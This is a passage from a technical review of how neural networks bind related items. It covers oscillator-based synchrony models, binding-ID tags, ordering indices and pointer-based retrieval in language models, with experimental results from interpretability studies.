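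A raised firing rate can mark only one group at a time. Several levels of activity could in principle mark several groups, but Roelfsema finds it hard to see how the brain would route each level separately. People who had to trace several curves also did so one after another. For grouping the parts of a visible object, the evidence favours the firing-rate account over synchrony. It is less clear how that account would apply to "John gives Mary a book", which requires three groups at once, unless the brain goes through them in turn or stores them some other way. Roelfsema also describes a study that hints at phase coding in working memory. Monkeys remembered two items, and researchers could decode each item slightly better at a particular phase of the rhythm, with the best phases about 5 milliseconds apart. But they could decode both items almost as well at every other phase.

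Von der Malsburg, who founded the theory, has also described the neural code in other terms. *Concerning the Neuronal Code* (2018) argues that the code consists of structured fragments of networks, which form through self-organisation.

### Networks built to synchronise

Whatever brains do, engineers can build synchrony into an artificial network. Most recent attempts use a model of coupled oscillators that the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto introduced in 1975. Each oscillator *i* has a phase *θ*ᵢ, its current position in the cycle, which changes at the rate

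*ω*ᵢ + Σ *J*ᵢⱼ sin(*θ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ)

where *ω*ᵢ is the oscillator's own frequency and *J*ᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator *j*. Take two oscillators with *ω* = 0 and *J* = 1, at phases of 0° and 90°. The first moves forward, because sin 90° is 1, and the second moves back at the same speed, so they meet at 45°. With a negative *J* they would push each other apart.

In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) replaced the ordinary units of image-processing networks with Kuramoto oscillators. Each oscillator is a vector of length one that can point in any direction in a space of several dimensions. Over a series of steps, its direction changes in response to the image and to the other oscillators. The connections between oscillators can come from attention. The network then passes the lengths of weighted sums of oscillators to later layers.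 Vectors that point the same way produce a long sum, while opposed vectors cancel, so this step detects synchrony.

Miyato and colleagues tested whether the networks could find the objects in an image without training on labelled objects. They grouped each network's output features into clusters and compared these with the true objects. The results below cover one set of computer-generated scenes (CLEVRTex) and two variants of it, and include slot-based models, which give each object its own vector, for comparison. They use a standard score that ignores the background, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

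| | Original scenes | New shapes and materials | Camouflaged objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator network | 88.5 | 87.7 | 77.0 |
| Original slot model (2020) | 62.4 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Best slot model in each test | 92.9 | 86.5 | 86.2 |

On a different measure, which compares the outlines of clusters and objects, the oscillator networks scored 59.7 on the original scenes, while the best slot model scored 68.7. On photographs, the oscillator networks did better than every rival on one dataset but not on another. The most relevant comparison is with networks that repeated ordinary attention or convolution steps in the same way but without oscillators. The oscillator networks beat these on all the computer-generated datasets, so the oscillators contribute something beyond repetition.

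This is evidence that synchrony can group the parts of an object across an image, but it doesn't test whether a network can bind each colour to the right shape. An image patch on the red square already contains both the square's colour and its location, and Shadlen and Movshon suggested that location makes this kind of binding relatively easy.

The design also lacks one of the two signals in the original theory, which is how strongly each neuron fires. Every oscillator has length one, so an oscillator can't indicate that a feature is absent. Miyato and colleagues therefore expect their network to do badly on tasks that require remembering whether something was present. *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (Fanaskov and Oseledets, 2025) proposes a remedy in which ordinary units represent firing strength and oscillators control how those units exchange information.

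Other designs build synchrony into attention. *Selective Synchronization Attention* (2026) replaces attention between tokens with a formula for synchronisation. *Kuramoto Attention* (Nunley, 2026) keeps the usual softmax weights but represents each token by a set of phases. Each token then moves its phases towards the weighted average of the phases it attends to. For fixed weights, this update is exactly a Kuramoto step.

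Nunley compared small language models of this kind with ordinary transformers of the same size, measuring how many bits each model needed to predict a byte of text (lower is better). On computer code, the oscillator model did slightly worse with one million parameters (1.235 against 1.223) and slightly better with five million (1.127 against 1.137). On Wikipedia text, the transformer did better at the smaller size, and the two were nearly equal at the larger size. In a trained model, each token's phases stayed close to those of the tokens it attended to, while the phases of all tokens spread out in the later layers. This pattern resembles separate synchronised groups, but Nunley did not test whether the tokens in a group were related in meaning.

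### Phase in an ordinary transformer

None of these networks is evidence that ordinary transformers synchronise. A standard transformer runs each layer once for each token, and an entry in a residual stream is a number with no timing. When the model writes text, it runs again for every new token, but unlike SHRUTI, it doesn't cycle repeatedly through the same few items. Attention also differs from a Kuramoto step. As Nunley points out, a standard model averages values that it has transformed with a learned matrix, so a token does not simply move towards the tokens it attends to.

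The rotations that many language models use to encode position are closer to phase. Each query and key is rotated by an angle proportional to its token's position, with different parts rotating at different rates. Kuramoto Attention compares the phases of tokens at positions *t* and *u* by computing cos(*θ*ₜ − *θ*ᵤ + *ω*(*t* − *u*)). Nunley interprets the rate *ω* as an oscillator's natural frequency and position as elapsed time.

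But this phase depends only on a token's position, so it is not a binding tag. If part of a vector rotates by 45° per token, the third and eleventh tokens have the same angle in every text, whether or not they concern the same object. To bind "red" to "square", a model would need a phase that the two words share because of the sentence's meaning.

The more abstract idea that items belonging together share a temporary tag does carry over to transformers. The tag could be a shared direction in the items' vectors instead of shared timing. Attention could then find the items by comparing tags, since a query that contains a tag gives a high score to keys that contain the same one. This comparison works for any content, so it avoids the need for a "red square" detector, which was a problem for the theory of the brain. The other general objection remains, because the model must still work out which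 tokens should share a tag.

The limit of a few groups does not carry over directly to transformers, because it came from the length of a cycle and the precision of spikes. Tags would soon crowd together if they all lay on one circle. When evenly spaced, neighbouring tags have a similarity of 0 if there are four of them, 0.71 if there are eight and 0.92 if there are sixteen. Thousands of dimensions leave room for far more tags. Pasqualetti and Guo (2026), in *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks*, found a related effect in a design for low-power hardware, where oscillators settle into positions that determine the attention weights. The design predicted text less accurately than softmax attention, but the gap shrank steadily as they increased the number of dimensions per oscillator from 2 to 32. A transformer's limit should therefore depend on how many distinct tags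 it has learned to use.

Researchers have since found binding tags in language models, and the timing theory suggests several tests for them. Swapping the tags of two entities should swap the model's answers about them, and the same change should work in texts about other things. Mistakes should mostly involve entities with similar tags, just as the timing theory predicts confusion between groups of neurons that fire at almost the same moment.

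Capacity could also show whether a tag stands for an entity or for an entity-property pair. Suppose one text gives four properties to each of three people, and another gives one property to each of twelve. If the model uses one tag per entity, as SHRUTI does, the first text needs only three tags and should be much easier than the second, which needs twelve. If the model uses one tag per pair, as LISA does, both texts need twelve tags, and it should make about as many mistakes on each.

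## How language models tag what belongs together

Synchrony theory held that items that belong together share a tag in the timing of neurons. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found shared tags in ordinary language models. They gave models short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and had the models complete a sentence about which city Alice or Bob lives in. A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text connects Thailand with Bob.

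Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract marker, which they called a binding ID. The vectors at "Alice" and "France" both contain the marker for the first pair, and the vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand" both contain the marker for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose marker matches his. The marker carries no information about Bob or Thailand. Under their hypothesis, only the word and the marker in each vector affect the answer.

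### Swapping vectors between texts

If the hypothesis is right, a country's vector should work equally well in another text, a property that Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability. Suppose a second text begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. "France" and "Italy" both belong to the first pair in their texts, so they should have the same marker. Replacing the vectors at "France" with those at "Italy" in every layer should therefore make the model answer that Alice lives in Rome. These swaps worked as predicted in LLaMA-30b and left the answer about the other person unchanged.

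This result rules out a simpler mechanism, in which attention copies "Alice" into the vector at "France" so that this vector holds the complete fact. Attention could do this because Alice comes before France in the text. But then the vector at "Italy" would contain Carol, and nothing would connect it to Alice. When the experimenters replaced both the person and the country, the model gave the right city for the new person. When asked about the original person, it spread its probability about evenly over the possible answers.

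The hypothesis also predicts position independence, meaning that the model matches people with countries by their markers and not by their positions in the text. LLaMA encodes position by rotating queries and keys, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. They gradually swapped the positions of the two people's vectors, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries' vectors had a small effect, but it favoured whichever country now came later, regardless of the person in the question. They treat this as a general bias towards recent tokens and correct for it when they measure accuracy.

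### Adding and subtracting tags

The simplest way to put a country and a marker into one vector is to add them:

Γ(*a*, *k*) = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*)

Here *a* is the country, *k* is the number of the pair (starting from 0), *f*(*a*) is a vector for the country and *b*(*k*) is the binding tag. The vectors for people have the same form but use their own *f* and *b*, so the tag on a person need not resemble the tag on that person's country.

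The difference between two tags is easy to estimate, though nobody can observe *b*(*k*) on its own. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the vector at the first country from the vector at the second and averaged the result over 500 samples. The countries average out, which leaves *b*(1) − *b*(0). Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags while leaving the countries in place. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b gave the answer that was correct in the original text after this change.

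| Tags exchanged | Asked about first person | Asked about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the edits had only damaged the tags, the model would have had to guess between two countries, and accuracy would have fallen to about 0.5. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers, so the answers depend on whether two tags match, not on which tag each item has.

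The edited pairings also carried over to further reasoning. In a harder task, the question listed the favourite colours of people living in various capitals and asked which colour Elizabeth likes, so the model had to work out her country, then its capital, then the colour. For the first person in the text, LLaMA-65b's accuracy fell from 0.73 to about 0.25 when the experimenters swapped only one set of tags, whichever set it was, and returned to 0.71 when they swapped both.

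Tags seem to form a continuous space. Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two pairs' tags in LLaMA-13b, and its accuracy fell to chance. They then added new tags made from weighted sums of real ones. Accuracy stayed near chance when the two new tags were close together and recovered when they were far apart, even when the new tags were unlike any measured in a text.

Another experiment bears on Jackendoff's problem of two, the problem of how a network keeps two instances of the same kind distinct. The texts contained three-part facts, such as that Carol from Italy likes arts and Carol from Japan likes hunting. Exchanging the tags of either the countries or the hobbies reversed the answers (accuracy 0.00), and exchanging both restored them (accuracy 1.00). The tags can therefore keep facts about two people with the same name separate, although each Carol also has her own token.

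### How general the tags are

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether tags are specific to a task by replacing the tags in texts about three people and their countries with tags measured in other tasks. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

| Where the tags came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| Sentences that list the people first, then the countries "respectively" | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
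| Colours and shapes | 0.71 |
| People and their biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The "respectively" sentences show that tags do more than mark which words share a sentence, since each of these sentences contains all the people and countries. Biographies did worst, perhaps because each spans many tokens and so has no single place for its tag.

The same edits worked better in larger models in the LLaMA and Pythia families, and Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large model they examined. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a task that required matching entities with attributes. Whether a binding-ID mechanism emerged depended on the diversity of the training data, not on the architecture. A signature of the mechanism appeared even in multilayer perceptrons,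 which have no attention. This partly answers Aizawa's complaint about arbitrary assumptions.

Models do not always use tags. Feng and Steinhardt found an exception in a multiple-choice format that listed the options before the question, for example "C: Negative" and "A: Positive". LLaMA-30b could not do this task, so they used Tulu-13b, a model trained further to follow instructions. They replaced the vectors at the end of the word "Negative" and at the space after it with vectors from a text in which the two labels were swapped. The word and its place in the list were the same in both texts, so the binding-ID hypothesis predicts no effect, but the model's answers switched almost completely. The vector at the option must have contained the label itself, a mechanism Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. A transformer can copy one item into another's vector when the word order allows it.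 The order also allowed it for Alice and France, so causal masking can't be why LLaMA used tags there.

### Reading whole facts from the tags

If tags record which items belong together, an observer should be able to use them to list the facts a model has taken from a text. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces a tool for doing this. The tool first uses linear probes to detect names, countries, occupations and foods at individual tokens. It then pairs each country, occupation or food with the name whose tag matches best, and outputs a proposition such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

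To compare tags, they had to find the binding subspace, the directions that tags occupy. They started with a text about two people and moved both tags to their midpoint, which reduced the model's probability of answering correctly to 0.5. Then they pushed the two people's vectors apart, one along a direction *x* and the other along −*x*, and did the same to the attributes along a direction *y*. This should raise the probability only if *x* and *y* match, as the tags for a person and that person's country do. If the increase is proportional to *x*ᵀ*Hy*, the matrix *H* records how well every direction for people matches every direction for attributes. They could estimate *H* from the second derivative of the probability, without a list of known tags. The strongest directions in *H* form the binding subspace.

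In Tulu-2-13b, a subspace of 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough to swap the bindings of two people. The subspace also worked for a third person, although it was calculated only from texts about two. A subspace trained directly to swap the bindings of the first two people failed to swap those of the second and third.

The complete tool recovered all six facts about two people from 97 per cent of simple template texts. This fell to 55 per cent when a language model rewrote the texts as short stories, and to 26 per cent after translation into Spanish. Part of the loss came from the probes for individual words. For example, the food probe got both foods right in 58 per cent of the Spanish texts. On a more lenient measure, which gives credit for each correct fact, the tool scored 0.90 on the stories and 0.78 on the Spanish texts. Asking the model directly scored 0.98 and 0.78.

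The probes had their clearest advantage over direct questions when something interfered with the model's answers. When the instruction "Always answer the opposite" preceded the template texts, direct questions recovered all the facts from only 7 per cent of the texts, while the probes did so from 98 per cent. The model had stored the right pairs but answered wrongly, so a wrong answer is not always a failure of binding.

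The method became less precise when a text described more people. In a text about three people, the tags of the second and third looked very similar. Feng and colleagues also found that the subspace partly captured the relative order of the words.

### Tags that count

Most of these texts mention the people and their countries in the same order, so a tag for "first pair" is indistinguishable from a tag for "first person mentioned" or "first country mentioned". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argued in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the tags mainly encode order.

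Dai and colleagues used texts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. They collected the vectors at the box name in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, most clearly around layer 8, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced them. The researchers called this an ordering index.

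They then moved the vector for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. One step made the model say that Box Z contains the stone, and two steps made it say the map. Further steps led to later objects, but not always one at a time. In this example, the third step still gave the map, and the fourth gave the string, skipping the coat. Each box seems to occupy a range on the line rather than a point, so a step can stay within one range or jump over another.

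Dai and colleagues tested whether the model tracks the boxes' order of mention or their position in the text. They put filler words such as "I will find out that" at the beginning, which moved every box to a later token but kept the order the same. Across fillers of different lengths, the boxes' coordinates correlated strongly with their order and almost not at all with the size of the shift. In another test, a long string of interjections separated the first box from the rest. The model still moved on to the next object, whereas steps of a fixed number of tokens would have put Box Z among the interjections.

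More surprisingly, the ordering index still appeared in texts that listed objects and boxes without saying that any object was in any box. The correlation between each object's coordinate and that of the box with the same rank was only slightly weaker. So the index primarily records order, whether or not two items belong together. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on such content-independent ordering as a common finding in research on language models. But Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that order alone is not enough to predict what models answer, because models also use other information to find the item in question.

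### A grid of entities and relations

A single number is not enough if a text gives several facts about each person, because a question about Jose could then concern where he was born or where he lives. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts with three entities and four relations, such as three people and the cities they were born in, live in, love and dislike. They had GPT-4o-mini turn these facts into short stories, 1,000 for each of five topics.

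Dai and colleagues labelled each of the twelve cities in a story with an entity index from 1 to 3 and a relation index from 1 to 4, numbered by first mention. They then used partial least squares, which finds the directions along which vectors and labels vary together most. With only two to five directions, it recovered both indices almost perfectly from Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, but not when the labels were random. The signal was strongest between about layers 10 and 20, so they used layer 15 for most of their analyses. The cities formed a rough grid when plotted along the first two directions, with a cell for each combination of entity and relation.

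The grid's regular appearance is weaker evidence than it seems. Partial least squares is fitted to the numeric labels, so it could find directions that line up twelve well-separated clusters as labelled even if the model kept them in no particular arrangement. Dai and colleagues also fitted unevenly spaced labels such as 1, 3, 9 and 27 nearly as well, and concluded that the vectors preserve order rather than exact numbers. But all these labels increase in the order of mention, so a scrambled set such as 3, 1, 4 and 2 would better test whether order matters. The line of seven boxes is stronger evidence for order, because principal component analysis doesn't use labels.

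The interventions show that the models use these directions. The questions used analogies so that a model couldn't answer simply by matching phrases. For example, one text said that Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin. The question then gave Sean and Perm as an example and asked what goes with Jose. Dai and colleagues moved the vector at "Berlin" towards thousands of points on the plane. The model's score for Berlin as the answer was highest when the vector was in its own cell and declined smoothly outside it. In some topics, however, two dimensions were too few to separate every cell.

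They could also change the target of the model's lookup. Shifting the relation index of the example city by one lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the same person's city under the next relation. Shifting the entity index of the name in the question also lowered the original answer's score, but raised that of the next person's city. Disturbing the cities' vectors along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, whereas disturbing them along random directions, as a control, had little or no effect.

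The relation index depends on the order in which the text first mentions the relations, rather than simply counting words within a sentence. If the text first says where Sean was born, then where he lives and then which city he loves, "loves" has index 3, even if it comes first in the sentence about Jose. Dai and colleagues reordered the facts about the second and third people, or left some out. Directions fitted to these altered texts still predicted the indices in the original ones, with an *R*² of around 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The method reached about 0.95 when it was fitted separately to 13 other arrangements of facts.

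It is less clear that models use the same grid for every topic. Directions fitted to one topic gave mixed results on others until Dai and colleagues added a correction vector. But they calculated a separate correction for each cell, so the correction could contain the index it was supposed to help recover. They acknowledge this possibility, and for some pairs of topics the correction alone predicted the indices better than the uncorrected vectors did. Feng and Steinhardt's tags are better evidence for a shared code, because moving them between tasks changed the model's answers.

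The grid also helps researchers read a model's bindings. In texts where a nurse is male and a CEO is female, Dai and colleagues used it to identify the right person from the gender word in 94 per cent of cases. Accuracy was about 83 per cent with the earlier method based on *H* and about 56 per cent from asking the model directly. In a collection of real documents, the indices were easier to recover when a document resembled the ones used for fitting, so the grid may be less regular in ordinary prose than in stories written for the experiment.

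### Between synchrony and tensor products

These tags have the main properties that synchrony theory attributed to moments in a cycle. They carry no content, exist only while the model processes a text, and connect the items that share them. Swapping the tags of two items swaps the model's answers about them, and the same tags work in texts on other subjects. As predicted, the model most easily confuses items with similar tags. The grid resembles Shastri and Ajjanagadde's SHRUTI more than LISA, because one entity index covers all the facts about a person and each fact doesn't need its own tag.

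These models add filler and tag, whereas a tensor product would multiply them. Addition is enough because each token's vector holds only one item and its tag. In the grid, the vector at "Berlin" holds a city, an entity index and a relation index, but that is also only one fact. A purely conjunctive code would not allow these edits, because a tag difference averaged over many countries would be useless for changing a particular country's tag.

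The model uses multiplication to compare tags. The matching score *x*ᵀ*H* *y* multiplies entries of a person's vector by entries of an attribute's vector, as attention does with queries and keys. A model can therefore store tags by addition but still need multiplication to use them. It would also need a richer code wherever one vector summarises several pairs, as happens at the full stops that McCoy and colleagues studied.

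In GPT-OSS, local edits worked poorly for changing a word's role, while Feng and Steinhardt reversed nearly every answer by editing only the tags at the people or the countries. The tasks may explain this difference, since finding one person's country requires a single match, but turning a sentence into a question involves the whole sentence.

### Whether an order index is a variable

Like the variables Marcus had in mind, the ordering index works with many different fillers. The "second entity" can be Bob, Box M or a radio, and the same shift along the index's direction works for all of them. But the model may be counting items without binding them. It could number the people and the countries, then match equal numbers, and still do well on texts that list both in the same order.

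Numbers assigned in order of mention can also show what belongs together, if a new item gets the number of the entity it belongs to rather than the next number in sequence. In some texts used by Dai and colleagues in 2026, a window, a glass and a keyboard each came with a country of manufacture before the text returned to the window and said it was designed in Germany. Germany was the fourth country mentioned, but its vector carried the index of the first object, the window. Feng and colleagues likewise found that expressions referring to the same person share a tag. In these cases, an entity's number depends on when it is first mentioned, and later facts about it get the same number.

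The evidence from the window texts comes from decoding, though, not from interventions. A more demanding test would list three people and then their countries in reverse order. If the tags track what belongs together, the last country should receive the first person's index. If the model instead counts each list separately, it will either answer wrongly or need some other mechanism.

Some tags don't depend on order of mention. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used texts in which the same thing has two colours, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. They found a subspace of at most four dimensions that controls which colour a model reports. The two statements came in random order, so a tag for "first" or "second" could not have reliably selected reality or the painting. Directions fitted to one kind of context, such as beliefs,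 also worked for others, such as the past or a hypothetical situation. This tag is at the token where the model looks up the answer, and it selects between values much as the relation index selects between facts about one person.

Even so, these indices differ from the variables of a computer program. Models confuse neighbouring order indices more easily than distant ones, as the skipped and repeated boxes show, whereas a program is no more likely to confuse *x*₁ with *x*₂ than with *x*₇. The relation index also carries some meaning. In the 2026 experiments, relations with similar meanings, such as hating and disliking a job, had similar representations in the grid. These results fit Smolensky's limitivism, which holds that symbolic descriptions of a network are useful approximations, better than they fit an exact symbol system. Researchers do not yet know what determines which entities get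 an index, or what happens to the index when something first mentioned as an attribute, such as a city, becomes the subject of its own facts.

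## How language models find the bound item

A model that uses binding tags still has its facts spread over many tokens, so it has to find the right fact to answer a question. Computer programs solve a similar problem with pointers, which hold the addresses of stored values so that the program can fetch them. Attention can work similarly. The model turns a pointer at the last token of the question into a query, and an address at an earlier token into a key. If the two match, attention copies the content stored beside the address to the last token.

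Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, call this pattern a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as "second character", both to the token that holds the content, where it serves as the address, and to the token that will need the content, where it serves as the pointer. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this because they read a text before they reach the question, and labelling content for later is more practical than answering every possible question in advance.

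### Tracking what two characters believe

In Prakash and colleagues' experiments, each story has two characters who work in a restaurant. Bob fills one container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what a character believes a container holds, or "unknown" if the character has no way of knowing. The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and ran each experiment on 80 stories whose questions it answered correctly.

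"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" proposes that the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks in order of mention, and that the vector at each drink also receives the numbers of its character and container. Suppose Carla, the second character, fills the second container with coffee. A question about Carla and her container brings "second character" and "second container" to the last token. Attention matches these to the same numbers at "coffee" and copies "second drink" to the last token, a step the paper calls a lookback. A second lookback uses "second drink" to fetch the word "coffee".

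To test this, they wrote a second story that reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. The answer to its question was tea, the first drink mentioned. They copied the vector at the last token of this story into the original run, where the right answer was coffee. If the vector already held the answer, the model should output "tea". If it held only a pointer to the first drink, the model should output "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is the wrong answer there and doesn't appear in the second story. Patches between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea". The model had therefore selected a place in the story before it retrieved the drink.

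If a story includes a sentence stating that one character can see the other, the answer to a question can change from "unknown" to a definite one. Patching that sentence changed the model's answer only up to layer 23, and patching the question changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but both together did. This is expected if the model uses a lookback, because replacing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched.

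### Three kinds of pointer

Stories with two characters can't show how well order works as an address in a long list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger used lists of up to 20 groups, such as people and what they love, and identified three kinds of pointer at the last token:

- A positional pointer gives the group's place in the list, such as "second group".
- A lexical pointer contains the word in the question, such as "Ann", and matches a token whose vector has taken up that word.
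- A reflexive pointer identifies the answer token itself.

Causal masking makes the reflexive pointer necessary. After "Tim loves tea", the model can use a lexical pointer to answer "What does Tim love?", because "tea" comes after "Tim" and its vector can contain the name. This doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because the vector at "Tim" receives no information about the later word "tea". But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model can copy the pointer from the earlier "tea" and pass it to the last token, where the model uses it to find "Tim".

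Gur-Arieh and colleagues found evidence for this route in Gemma-2-2b. When they blocked attention in layers 8 to 12 from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence, accuracy fell to 6 per cent on questions that need a reflexive pointer. On questions that a lexical pointer can answer, accuracy stayed at 90 per cent even when they blocked attention from the question's word to every item in the list.

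To tell the pointers apart, they used pairs of texts like these:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Counterfactual: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

In one experiment, researchers copied the vector at the last token of the counterfactual prompt into the original run, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. Each pointer then led to a different answer.

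| Pointer from the counterfactual | What it finds in the original | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional: second group | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical: Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive: pie | Pete loves pie | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | Tim loves tea | tea |

An output of "pie" is ambiguous, because the copied vector might already contain the answer. A further test therefore used a counterfactual answer that was absent from the original prompt, such as "cod". Patching the same layer did not make the model output "cod", but patching the next layer did. At the earlier layer, the vector apparently held a pointer to "cod", which the model could not follow because the word was not in the original prompt.

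### Why the middle of a list is hard

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on all nine models and ten tasks on two of them. In lists of 20 groups, the positional pointer determined the answer almost entirely when it indicated a group at the start or end of the list. When it indicated a group in the middle, it explained only about 20 per cent of answers. The lexical pointer had more influence there if the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive pointer had more if the answer came first. Most answers that matched none of the three pointers came from groups near the one the positional pointer indicated.

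The number of groups matters more than the length of the text. Padding shorter lists to the length of a 20-group list changed the results little.

The ends are easier, perhaps partly because a group there has only one neighbour. If a pointer scores 10 against its own group's address and 9 against each neighbour's, and all other groups are ignored, softmax gives its own group 58 per cent of the weight when that group is in the middle and 73 per cent when it is at either end.

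*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the addresses are also unevenly spaced. Zhou gave models lists of facts, such as that Alice eats the apple and Bob eats the pear, and measured how the vector at the last token changed when the question switched from one person to another. Zhou then averaged these changes over many lists and applied them to new ones. For example, adding the average change from the first fact to the second made a model answer a question about the first person with the second person's food. In lists of four facts, such edits produced the intended answer 84 per cent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54 per cent in Gemma-3-4B and 36 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B.

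In lists of up to eight facts, later addresses were closer together. Edits reached an address more often when it was further from its nearest neighbour, and this distance explained 82 per cent of the variation in success within models. Edits succeeded most often for the first fact and less often towards the middle, with a slight rise for the last fact in most lists.

Zhou's results also indicate that models number the facts rather than the names, at least in the token that queries for a number. If Alice and Bob eat the apple and Carol eats the pear, Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96 per cent of cases where the question was about someone in Carol's position, the vector was closer to the typical vector for the second fact than to the typical vector for the third.

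### How well the mixture predicts a model

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three pointers in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*ₚ*N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*ₗ[*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ[*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers indicate. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive pointers each support a single group. The positional pointer supports a range of groups, described by a bell curve *N* centred on *p*. The curve's width *σ* depends on *p*, and the weights *w*ₗ and *w*ᵣ depend on *l* and *r*.

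They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b's answers after patches like the one above, using a task about musicians and their instruments. The table shows how closely several versions of the formula matched the model's probabilities on combinations of *p*, *l* and *r* left out of the fit, averaged over three types of question. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

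| Version | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All three pointers | 0.95 |
| All three, with position indicating exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, indicating exactly one group | 0.44 |

Treating retrieval as an exact positional pointer, as earlier studies did, does worse than treating all groups as equally likely. The researchers averaged the probability distributions over 150 patches for each combination of pointers before comparing them, so the 95 per cent agreement does not mean that the formula predicts 95 per cent of individual answers.

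The patches also create conflicts that do not occur in ordinary text, where all the available pointers lead to the same group. When the researchers made the positional pointer agree with one of the others, the model consistently selected the group they shared. An imprecise positional pointer therefore does little harm as long as another pointer can correct it.

Longer texts weaken this correction. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups, up to a total of 10,000 tokens. Gemma-2-2b still used much the same mixture when the filler had made the text ten times as long. With still more filler, the lexical pointer lost influence and the positional pointer became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, position provided almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first group.

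They suggest that this could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models overlook information in the middle of long texts. A complete explanation would also have to account for why models differ. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) summarises evidence that some models favour the beginning of a text and others the end, and that the bias also varies with the length of the text and the task.

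### The mixture depends on the architecture

All nine of those models use rotations to encode position in every layer. Many newer models vary the encoding between layers, for example by leaving it out of some. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) ran the same patching test on 13 models of the older type and nine of the newer. Among answers that matched one of the three pointers, the positional pointer was the most common match in every older model but in none of the newer ones. Its share was 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, and 22 per cent in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-4, a newer one.

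These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that had the same training but different position encodings. One model used rotations in every layer. Another used them only in the half of its layers where attention reaches back no more than 128 tokens. In the second model, 10 per cent of answers followed the positional pointer, compared with 18 per cent in the first, and the lexical share was 69 per cent, compared with 57. A probe was also less accurate at identifying a group's place in the list (83 per cent against 95), though it identified the object in the group equally well. A third model with the same short-range layers, but rotations throughout, showed no such shift, so the change in encoding seems to be responsible.

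The two models make different mistakes. Enouen and Galhotra hid four numbers in a long text, each labelled with a key of four words, and asked for one of them. The model with rotations throughout scored 97 per cent when the keys had no words in common and 85 per cent when they shared two. The other model scored 88 and 57 per cent. But when asked to return every value stored under one key, the other model scored 81 per cent and the model with rotations throughout only 35. A lexical pointer works well for finding everything that matches a description, but it can retrieve the wrong item when descriptions are similar.

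Models also differ in where they hold binding information. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) found it in the queries and keys of the relevant attention heads in Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in Llama models. The prompt may matter as well. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), removing an object from one box also affected the model's scores for nearby boxes, but much less when the prompt included two worked examples.

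### Choosing an option before finding its letter

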